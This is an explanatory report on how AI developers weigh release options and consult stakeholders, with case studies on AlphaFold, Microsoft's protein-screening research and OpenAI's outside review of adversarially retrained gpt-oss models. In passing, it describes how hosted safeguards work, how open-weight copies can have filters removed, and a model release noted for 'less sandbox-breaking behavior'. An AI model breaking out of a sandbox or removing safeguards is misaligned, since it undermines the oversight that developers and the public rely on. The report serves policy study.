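# Engaging Stakeholders in Decisions to Release AI Models

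## Release options and the people a release affects

An AI model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other output. It stores what it learned in its weights, which *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) defines as the statistical parameters behind a model's core behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Release means making a model, or part of one, available to people outside the team that built it. Release deliberation means deciding whether to do that, for whom, in what form and on what conditions.

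Bateman and colleagues, eighteen people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups, observed that a fairly small number of for-profit firms had made most release decisions about highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a release, so the decision depends partly on how much risk and uncertainty the people making it will accept. The group called such choices value judgements. Technical skill gives nobody special authority over value judgements, which is a large part of why people ask whether outsiders should be involved.

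### From holding back to open weights

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, based the levels on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. More open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. Separately, the developer can publish or withhold material that helps others assess the model, such as evaluation results and a description of the training data, and material that helps others rebuild it, such as training code.

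A developer that doesn't release a model keeps full control of it, but outsiders have little evidence about how it behaves. In 2022, the public knew about Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, but only their developers could study them. As Solaiman pointed out, a company can choose flattering samples to publish, so an announcement is a poor basis for judging what a model does.

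Hosted access keeps the model on the developer's servers. People send requests through a web page or an API (an interface for other software) and get back only the output. Vetted access is hosted access limited to users the developer has checked. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one underlying model in both forms. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

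Vetting tells the developer who the users are and lets it cut off individual users. But Solaiman noted that a developer cannot fully see whether an approved user shares a password or a screen. Vetting also makes the developer responsible for deciding who gets access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, sets out three tiers of access that security teams must apply for. Sometimes a government also decides who gets access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model that June to customers the administration had approved.

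With general hosted access, the developer can still log use, block accounts, limit how many requests each person makes and change the model's behaviour. Anthropic kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, a policy it admitted hurt it with customers. Classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, sent questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. The company was later able to loosen these controls. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version.

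Anthropic could also switch the model off, and had to do so days after the launch. On 12 June the US government barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls and that the ban included foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Mythos 5 returned to a small group two weeks later, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model within hours and restore it later. But withdrawal also cuts off harmless users, someone other than the developer may force it, and it doesn't recall anything the model has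 already produced.

Releasing a model's weights lets other people run their own copies. Solaiman separates downloadable models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the remaining components, including the training data. Those components matter a great deal to people studying how a model was made, but publishing them hardly affects the developer's control over it. Anyone running a downloaded copy can remove its filters without the developer knowing. Existing copies will keep working even if the developer takes the files off its site, publishes a better version or goes to court over a breach of the licence. Bateman and colleagues describe the harmful effects of open weights as potentially irrevocable, and as very hard or impossible to monitor or restrict with current technology. Checking who downloads the model is an unreliable barrier, because people can pass the files on.

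The developer's loss of control partly benefits users. Someone with a local copy can keep sensitive data on their own systems and count on the model staying the same, whereas a hosted model can change without notice, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. Hosting gives the developer the means to control use, but Bateman and colleagues warn that a hosted model is less safe than it could be if the developer barely monitors use or enforces its terms.

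Staged release means widening access, or releasing more capable versions, in steps with a review between them. Solaiman treated it as a separate level of release, but it describes the order in which a developer uses the other options. The developer can restrict access again as long as the weights stay in house. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

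The release option affects when developers need to consult people. If someone objects to a hosted model a month after launch, the developer can still change its filters or user list. With open weights, people have to object before the release, because later objections can only influence the next one.

### Availability and usable access

Releasing a model makes it available but doesn't ensure that a given person can use it. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money a person needs, technical usability covers how easily they can operate the model, and utility covers what they can get out of it once it runs.

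A lack of resources can keep people from using a model even when its weights are publicly available. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors, even in compressed form. At early 2025 prices, these cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, more than many university groups could afford.

A chat window is the clearest example of technical usability, because it lets people without technical training use a model, including people who intend harm. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps built on image generators that people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. An interface can also limit what users do. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside Anthropic's vetting programme could still use Mythos 5.2 inside a product that scans code for flaws. In that case, the product's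 design partly replaces vetting of the user.

A model's utility depends partly on the languages it handles. The comparison by Solaiman and colleagues lists eight languages for Llama 3.1, and Swahili is not one of them, but it does list Swahili for GPT-4, a hosted model whose weights OpenAI did not release. A Swahili speaker might well have found GPT-4 more useful than Llama 3.1, the open model. People's answers about whether a developer should "open" a model are therefore less informative than they seem, unless those people are also told who could run it and for what purposes.

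### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. When police use facial recognition, the officer running the software is a direct stakeholder, and a person it wrongly matches to a suspect is an indirect one. A person shown in a fake sexual image is also an indirect stakeholder. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, likewise count affected people who never use a system among those who should take part in its design.

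The indirect effects of a release can be welcome, and some are also burdensome. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, only to vetted customers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company also sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the people who maintain the Linux operating system. This gave the maintainers work to do even if they had no access to the model. A developer that consults only prospective customers would overlook people like them.

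### Why ask them, and how much say to give

Jauhar and colleagues' practical case for participation is that the public holds information that decision makers would struggle to get in any other way. *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, gives the example of a chatbot persona. Ordinary user testing shows which persona people prefer, whereas the fuller inquiry the paper describes examines what happens to someone who comes to depend on that persona for wellness advice. But a developer who cares only about information can stop asking once the answers start repeating or a better source of data turns up.

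People also have a claim to be heard because they bear the consequences of a release, even when they have no new information to offer. Someone at risk of a wrongful arrest has that claim even if the engineers already know the error rate. Solaiman observed that large technology companies rarely employ the people AI systems affect most, and argued that those people need the power to shape such systems or opt out of them. But Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of people when it described the deployment of Fable 5. At that scale almost everybody bears some consequence, so the claim, even if sound, may not help decide whom to consult.

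Letting people take part in a decision may also make it more legitimate, in that those who lose by it have some reason to accept it. Jauhar and colleagues describe how the Delhi government decided on its own to install surveillance systems in classrooms. Teachers and parents resisted, and the matter ended up in the High Court. The case shows that skipping consultation can lead to resistance and litigation, though not that consultation would have won the objectors over. People can also accept a decision for bad reasons, such as good publicity. Jauhar and colleagues warn of co-optation, where powerful actors use participants to lend legitimacy to what they wanted anyway. Partnership on AI lists reducing harm among companies' incentives for engagement, alongside avoiding reputational risk and general public relations.

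Informing people, consulting them and sharing a decision with them can be distinguished by what their answers could change. A developer that informs people tells them what it is doing, as Anthropic does when it notifies Fable users that another model has answered. A developer that consults people asks for their views but keeps the decision. A developer that shares the decision gives outsiders a vote or a veto. Examples of shared decisions are easier to find outside AI. Jauhar and colleagues cite an Indian law under which the state can acquire land for certain private projects only if 80% of affected families consent. The same law requires a public discussion of the project's social impact, which on its own would be consultation.

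Partnership on AI cautions against ranking these aims and recommends deciding on the purpose first, then choosing a method that fits it. That is reasonable advice for a developer that lacks information, since interviews or a survey may supply all it needs. The advice is less satisfying for the family on the land. If people should be involved because of what they stand to lose, consulting them while remaining free to ignore every answer only partly addresses that concern, and it falls further short when the release can't be reversed.

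Researchers began to debate release seriously in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released them in stages. Partnership on AI and others then worked on publication norms, which are shared expectations about how to publish research that others could misuse. In 2021, Emily Dinan and colleagues applied value-sensitive design to release decisions, dividing what a developer needs to find out before a release into conceptual, empirical and technical questions. Researchers at Stanford University later called for community norms on releasing large models and proposed a review board.

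## Conceptual input: purposes, affected groups and values

Before consulting anyone about a release, a developer has to work out what the model is for, whom the release could affect and what those people care about. In value-sensitive design, this is conceptual work. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes everyday things such as morning tea, but they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and human welfare.

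### Three kinds of inquiry

Conceptual inquiry deals with questions that people can largely answer by thinking and reading: who the direct and indirect stakeholders are, how a technology could benefit or harm them, and how to weigh one value against another. It also includes defining those values. Trust, for instance, can mean expecting a machine to work correctly, or making yourself vulnerable to other people in the belief that they won't harm you. Researchers who ask the public about trust without choosing a meaning will have trouble interpreting the answers.

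In empirical inquiry, researchers study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical inquiry, they study the technology to find out which values its design supports or hinders, or they design technology that supports those values better. For example, blurring the images in an office video link gives workers more privacy but makes it harder for their colleagues to see who is there.

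Friedman and colleagues use a project on web cookies, the small files that sites store on a visitor's computer, to show why the inquiries need repeating. The project team began with informed consent and took five criteria for it from research ethics. People must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, choose freely, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. The team then assessed two web browsers against these criteria as they developed from 1995 to 1999. In 1999, both still accepted every cookie by default, and neither gave users information about the potential harms.

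Next, the team built its own cookie controls into a third browser. Evaluating them led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face too many consent requests may stop reading them and click automatically, so a browser could meet the five original criteria and still undermine consent. The team had to revise its concept of consent after seeing a design in use, and a developer that defines consent for a chatbot demo before anyone has tried the demo should expect to do the same.

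### Finding the people a release affects

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) recommends listing as many groups of indirect stakeholders as possible before choosing among them. It then gives priority to people the technology strongly affects, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that are somewhat affected. Some such rule is necessary because, for certain technologies, everyone could count as an indirect stakeholder. But the rule provides no way to compare a severe effect on a few people with a mild effect on millions.

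The same person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. An urban planner who uses a simulation to assess road plans is a direct stakeholder, but is also an indirect one if the roads will cross the planner's own town. Some people also need help to take part. Junior employees may fear the consequences of criticising a system their employer wants, so the developer has to give them a low-risk way to raise concerns. Young children may need an advocate to represent them.

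A study of office windows shows what a developer can miss by consulting only users. The researchers wanted to know whether a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside would benefit office workers as a real view does. While identifying stakeholders, they realised that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men were concerned about their privacy. In preliminary results, the passers-by worried more than the office workers about where the images might appear.

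Once the developer has identified the groups, it lists the benefits and harms for each and works out which values they involve. Sometimes the value is obvious, as with an invasion of privacy. A better mood from a view of the plaza is harder to classify, because it could matter for psychological welfare, creativity, productivity and physical health, provided mood affects them. As a starting point, Friedman and colleagues list 12 values that often come up in system design: human welfare, ownership, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. They say the list is incomplete.

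Engineers need more than the name of a value to know what to build. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) breaks each value into norms and each norm into design requirements. In a given setting, privacy might call for informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased, and informed consent might require people to opt in. Logic alone doesn't settle these steps, so two people who both value privacy can disagree about what it requires. Writing the steps down helps them find where they disagree.

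### An invented case: a model that repairs software

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that finds flaws in software and writes repairs for them. An attacker could use it to find flaws and exploit them. The laboratory could publish the weights, offer hosted access to everyone or offer it only to vetted users. It brings together 100 stakeholders to inform the decision: 45 developers and researchers, 40 general users and 15 maintainers, who keep programs working after release. Attackers can reach the maintainers' software over the internet, and none of the maintainers will use the model.

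| Group | Likely benefit | Likely harm | Values involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 developers and researchers | Faster repairs; a model to study and build on | Blame for a faulty repair they accepted | Autonomy, accountability |
| 40 general users | Repairing small programs without training | Relying on repairs they cannot check | Universal usability, trust |
| 15 maintainers | Users may send them working repairs | Attackers may find flaws before they do; more reports to handle | Security, fairness |

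The maintainers are the smallest group, but they qualify for priority because a successful attack would affect them severely. They would also do much of the repair work without getting the model's other benefits. The groups overlap more than the table suggests. A maintainer who planned to use the model would belong with the developers but would have the same reasons to fear an attack as the other maintainers. The laboratory also chose the group sizes, and they don't show how many people each group represents.

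### Eight elements of a release decision

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) is specifically about releasing chatbots. "E2E" (end-to-end) models learn to turn a message directly into a reply. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Facebook. The team proposed eight elements for researchers to consider, as guidance rather than rules, and didn't want the framework to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances.

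Two imaginary cases illustrate this, both involving the same chatbot, trained mainly on English conversations from the internet. In the open-weights case, researchers want to publish the weights so other academics can reproduce and build on their work. In the demo case, they also want to put the chatbot on a website for non-experts to try.

*Intended use* comes first. Researchers should state the purpose early, check later whether it has drifted, and ask whether the planned form of release is necessary to achieve it. In the open-weights case, the purpose is to advance research, but someone might also build a product on the model. The demo's purpose might be to collect conversation data with users' consent, or to show the public what such models can and cannot do. If the researchers only want to inform the public, the demo is enough and they have no reason to publish the weights.

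The *audience* differs in size and skill. Researchers who publish weights can't easily predict how many people will use them, though most users will probably know something about machine learning. With the demo, the researchers can cap the number of users, but members of the public may expect more of a chatbot than it can deliver. Language matters in both cases. Dinan and colleagues note that adding "please" makes a request polite in English, but some Arabic speakers would find doing so awkward between close friends.

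To *envision impact*, the researchers think through possible benefits and harms before measuring any. They can look at what happened after similar work, ask how their own model differs, and imagine how a science fiction writer would turn it into a dystopia. The framework warns against deciding on imagined harms alone. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later version of the framework, adds that safeguards have drawbacks too. For example, a chatbot that avoids all medical topics also withholds safe, general advice.

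*Impact investigation* means measuring the impacts the researchers have envisioned, such as how often the chatbot gives an offensive reply. The authors supplied software tests to help with this. For the demo, the researchers can also run a trial with a small group that resembles the intended audience. Because they choose what to measure from their list of envisioned impacts, a harm that nobody thought of is likely to go unmeasured.

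That is one reason for *wider viewpoints*, meaning advice from specialists and from people the release could affect. Dinan and colleagues recommend such advice throughout, but made it a separate element to stress its importance. Their two examples are narrower than the principle, and neither includes indirect stakeholders. They suggest talking to outside researchers and potential users or holding a workshop in the open-weights case, and gathering feedback from trial users in the demo case.

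*Policies* are the conditions of release. For open weights, the researchers might choose a restrictive licence, staged release or release on request. Reviewing requests limits unintended uses but could take a lot of staff time. For the demo, they could require a password, set a minimum age or stop admitting people after a certain number. They could also withdraw access if a new danger appears, which they can't do with open weights.

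*Transparency* also depends on the audience. The researchers might publish a model card with the weights, which describes the model's intended uses and test results. Demo users may skip anything that long, so a short notice could name the institution responsible, explain the known risks and how to report a problem, and make clear that the user is talking to a machine.

The last element is *feedback to model improvement*. In the open-weights case, users could report problems on a public page that the researchers monitor. In the demo case, they could report them through the chat interface. The researchers could respond in both cases by releasing a better version, but it would reach all users automatically only in the demo case.

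Applying the elements to the coding model reveals a disagreement over purpose. Hosted access might be enough for repairing software, but researchers who want to study the model's internals would need its weights. Open weights would also be available to attackers. The 15 maintainers will never open the model's interface, so a feedback button there would not reach them, and the laboratory would have to give them another way to report problems.

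### How well researchers foresee impacts

The framework relies on foresight, and the largest body of evidence on how researchers attempt it comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 its organisers required authors to describe the potential positive and negative consequences of their work. About 9% of submissions left the statement out, but the organisers insisted on one in the final version of every accepted paper. Most of the statements submitted were about 100 words long.

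For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed statements from the 1,899 accepted papers in random order, stopping after 300, when new statements added little. Some authors described consequences in detail, such as those of using their method in parole decisions. Others named a broad field without explaining how their work would affect it, or argued that the consequences depended entirely on the application. Some mentioned only positive consequences, although the instructions asked for negative ones too.

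Lack of effort may explain part of this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement, and respondents regarded it as a burden. The organisers had given authors little official guidance and hadn't required them to consult the people affected. The statements therefore show what researchers write with little time and help, and researchers may be able to foresee much more.

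They also don't establish whether the predictions were accurate. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) extended the analysis to all 1,898 statements in its dataset, comparing them by subject, country and type of employer. But both studies examined what researchers wrote and appeared within a year of the conference, too early for most consequences to show.

In 2011, San Francisco's school district adopted an algorithm that matched children to schools using families' ranked choices. The district hoped this would make access fairer and classrooms more diverse, but by 2018 diversity had fallen, many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the district had voted to redesign the system. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated why in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, using policy documents, 13 interviews with parents, 12 online discussions and data on 4,594 kindergarten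 applicants.

The designers had assumed that families would know their preferences among all the schools and report them truthfully. Many families tried to game the system, although in theory none could gain by misreporting. Those with little time or money struggled to find out about schools or to get children to distant ones. The designers had named worthwhile values but misjudged what would serve them. However, Robertson and colleagues heard mostly from better-off parents. All 12 households that gave details included someone with a university degree, and only one reported a low income, so the interviews probably understate the barriers that poorer families faced.

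Researchers have since built tools to make foresight more systematic. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, made 24 cards that prompt designers to set values against potential harms. When 30 designers tried a version on a separate website, they liked the content but found it awkward to leave their usual software to use it. The team moved the cards to an online whiteboard and added a map for tensions between values, then asked 12 designers to think aloud during a design task and interviewed them. The designers said the toolkit helped them anticipate harms, which is encouraging, but the team did not check whether they identified more harms, or more realistic ones, than they would have without the cards.

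Other tools start from records of harm. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight as a tool that finds past incidents resembling the application a developer is building. RiskLens itself ranks past incidents for a planned product according to the product's technical features, how it operates and who uses it. Such records help developers avoid overlooking familiar problems, but are less useful for a capability that no earlier product had. *ECHO* (2025) argues for considering both the field of application and each person's role when anticipating harm. For the coding model, that would mean working through a flaw-finding session from both the maintainer's and the user's perspectives.

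### Who draws up the list

Whoever chooses the stakeholders and values can determine much of the outcome before anyone gives an opinion. If the laboratory left out the 15 maintainers, it would consult only prospective users of the coding model. A value dam is a rule that removes any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object. If the laboratory also used one, open weights might remain an option only because the people most likely to object were absent. The choice of values can have the same effect. Security isn't among the 12 values that Friedman and colleagues list, although they mention elsewhere that it often conflicts with privacy and trust. A laboratory that used the list as a questionnaire would not ask the maintainers about security, their main concern.

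Friedman and colleagues, who are proponents of the method, accept in their 2017 survey that a ready-made list of values can entrench some values at the expense of others that matter just as much. They ask designers to justify which groups they consult and which they leave out. They also recommend that designers describe their own background and distinguish the values the project has committed to from their personal values and those of the stakeholders.

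UrbanSim, a program for simulating how cities grow, shows how this can work. Its designers tended to favour environmental protection but had promised to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, so they scheduled regular reviews to check that they did. They committed themselves to only three values: fairness, accountability and democracy. Beyond those, users could choose which results to compare, such as farmland lost or the share of journeys made on foot. This left more of the choice to stakeholders, although the designers still decided which results to offer.

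Aizenberg and van den Hoven would take the main values from outside the project, starting with the four that underlie the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. A developer can't easily drop one of these just because it is inconvenient, and the charter has a wider mandate than any design team. They concede that other cultures might choose differently. Values this broad also rarely decide a release. Someone who wants open weights can appeal to the freedom to study and modify a model, and a maintainer can appeal to solidarity with the people who would have to deal with the attacks. The developer would still have to choose between their interpretations.

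These replies make the developer's influence easier to see and criticise, but most of it remains. Repeating the inquiries helps because people outside the team can name a group or a value that the team missed. But the office-window researchers heard from the passers-by only because they had thought to ask them. The laboratory could publish its draft list of stakeholders early enough for others to ask to be added. It would then have to decide whose requests to accept, and the people who merely rely on the maintainers' software might never hear about the list.

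## Empirical input: what specialists, users and the public tell developers

By asking stakeholders what they think, a developer can replace some of its guesswork with evidence. For release decisions, developers have mostly consulted specialists, who can help judge whether a model would make serious misuse easier. Developers have also asked the public for its views, though usually about something other than release.

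To judge how much a consultation contributed, outsiders need to know who took part, what the developer showed them, what they advised and what the developer changed. Developers rarely publish all of this. They also write most of the public accounts, and they have an interest in making their consultations look careful and influential.

### AlphaFold 2: advice that changed the release

AlphaFold, an AI system developed by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In 2020, while preparing the second version for an international assessment of such systems, the company began to consider how to share it. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues explain in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) that many of the risks and opportunities lay outside DeepMind's expertise. The company therefore consulted more than 30 leading figures in fields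 including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental or deliberate harm. Discussions with experts persuaded it that AlphaFold 2 would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain. The experts cautioned that future advances would need their own careful assessment. Many of them argued strongly for free and widespread access to AlphaFold 2.

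The experts also persuaded DeepMind to include predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, which the company had considered leaving out. Experimental biologists explained that they needed a reliable confidence measure for each part of a prediction, so that they could tell when to use it and when to try another method. DeepMind labelled the low-confidence predictions prominently. A developer worried about misleading people might well have thought it safer to remove them, and only the people who would use the predictions could say that a clear warning served them better.

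The experts also encouraged DeepMind to give hands-on support to underfunded fields, such as research on tropical diseases that mainly affect poor countries. DeepMind formed partnerships with groups including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which was working on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

An internal review committee then endorsed the release. DeepMind published the code and, with a European public research institute, opened a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because little more than a year had passed since the release and a developer cannot reliably find out how people use a public database.

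Kavukcuoglu and colleagues identify the experts only by field. They report the main themes of the discussions, but not what DeepMind showed the experts or how many disagreed. Still, they name a specific plan that DeepMind dropped on the experts' advice, which is better evidence of influence than a general statement that the advice was valuable.

### AlphaFold 3: a dispute over access

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues report that more than 50 experts were consulted over AlphaFold's whole development, in fields ranging from virology and DNA synthesis to national security. That total may include the 30 or more from the earlier consultation.

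DeepMind staff and outside experts assessed the likelihood and impact of possible risks and benefits, and an internal safety council reviewed their assessment. DeepMind concluded that releasing AlphaFold 3 would be safe and would not materially increase risk compared with other structure-prediction tools already available. Griffin and colleagues do not report how far the experts agreed, or name anything DeepMind changed because of their input.

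This time DeepMind published neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use most of the model's capabilities for free on a web server, but only for non-commercial purposes. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology press, describes a server that accepted 10 requests a day, later raised to 20, and let users choose small molecules only from a fixed list, so chemists could not test new candidate drugs. DeepMind also tried out screening on the server by blocking a small number of viral protein sequences.

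Many structural biologists were angry that DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3 without its code. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that nobody could properly check the claims in the AlphaFold 3 paper. Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten people who wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. DeepMind had published a step-by-step outline of the software, but the letter writers estimated that turning it into a working program would take months. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told GEN that without the weights, researchers could not study when the model succeeds and fails, which they had done with AlphaFold 2.

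The letter had an effect within about a week. After more than 500 people had signed, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs recorded the release on 11 November 2024. According to a *Nature* news report reposted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also links the code's release to the petition. The companies may already have been considering a wider release, but they had not promised one when they published the paper.

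More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May, including prominent structural biologists, students and a self-described "Concerned Citizen". At least two names appeared twice in the mid-May list. A petition like this shows that many people in a field feel strongly, but not what share of the field agrees, because people who were content with the server had nothing to sign.

The expert consultation concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release, so it doesn't explain why DeepMind restricted access. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal weighs when deciding whether authors must publish code. In Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student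 who had signed the letter, argued that DeepMind itself had never given biosecurity as a reason.

DeepMind had consulted experts on risks and benefits, but its dispute with users was about how much scientific access to give up for the sake of a sister company's business. No published account suggests that it asked scientists about this beforehand. Scientists could still change the outcome afterwards because they wanted more access, which a developer can grant at any time. A petition for less access would have come too late if the weights had already been public.

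An earlier DeepMind release involved even less outside scrutiny. In September 2023 the company published the code of AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson cites a report that the company's responsible AI team and one anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed the decision. They may have been right, but others cannot evaluate the expert's judgement without knowing who the expert was or what their reasoning was.

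Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a later and more continuous form of specialist input, through more than 15 partnerships in 12 months with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups. Partners help the company understand threats, test its models and build safeguards, and trusted researchers get access to some systems. The announcement gives no example of a partner's advice changing a release, so it is weaker evidence of influence than the story of AlphaFold 2's low-confidence predictions.

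### Microsoft and the publication of a security flaw

Microsoft had to decide how much to publish about a danger it had found in other people's tools. Its researchers had used AI protein-design software to generate altered versions of hazardous proteins, such as the poison ricin. In computer-based tests, the altered versions evaded the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to detect dangerous orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023 and remained confidential while the researchers worked on fixes with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The company delayed publication until screening providers had widely adopted the fixes.

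A detailed account of the method could help an attacker, so Microsoft discussed what to publish with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint to limit the risk.

The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Microsoft gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit. Researchers who want the material must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. The non-profit sorts the material into tiers by hazard and can declassify it when the risk subsides. Microsoft also paid into an endowment so the arrangement would not depend on a yearly budget.

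Although Microsoft was publishing research findings rather than releasing a model, its solution closely resembles vetted access. It was a compromise between the two sides, since scientists can still reproduce the work once someone has checked who they are. But Microsoft names no participants and doesn't report how many took each side or who proposed the tiers, so it is hard to tell whether the deliberation produced the compromise or confirmed one that the company already favoured. The groups it lists also don't include the ordinary researchers who would have to apply for access. Secrecy partly explains this, since each additional participant would have known about the flaw before the fixes were in place.

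Protein designers have also tried to agree on rules for their whole field. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes a 2023 summit that the institute held for computational biologists, ethicists, publishers and government representatives. In 2024, more than 170 research team leaders signed shared standards, including a commitment to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Such commitments apply to many labs at once, but they are a form of self-regulation, since the signatories are largely people who build or use the tools.

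### The outside review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights. Because attackers could retrain them, testing only the released versions would have understated the risk. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's team retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to maximise its dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to see whether it could reach "High" capability, a risk threshold in the company's safety policy.

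OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess the method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. They could also question the research team for an hour. OpenAI then took their comments into account when it ran experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

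OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the way they drew out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an attacker with more resources than the paper assumed, or a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then published the result.

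The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported acting on 11. The table lists the six that METR marked as urgent, then three urgent ones that OpenAI declined.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Reran all models on a corrected version and added a similar test with material not available online |
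| Retrain the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which another model had inserted errors |
| Show how results change when the model gets more attempts or computing time | Added plots, covering both fields by its own account but only one test by METR's |
| State what skill, data and computing power a low-resource attacker would have | Defined this attacker in the paper |
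| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported refusals before and after retraining |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability | Described a holistic process and explained why it used ProtocolQA, but kept the thresholds private |
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in every test | Declined, expecting little gain from repeating the tests |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly | Declined, because no other test supplied the same evidence |
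| Compare open and closed models after adjusting for refusals | Declined, because closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks |

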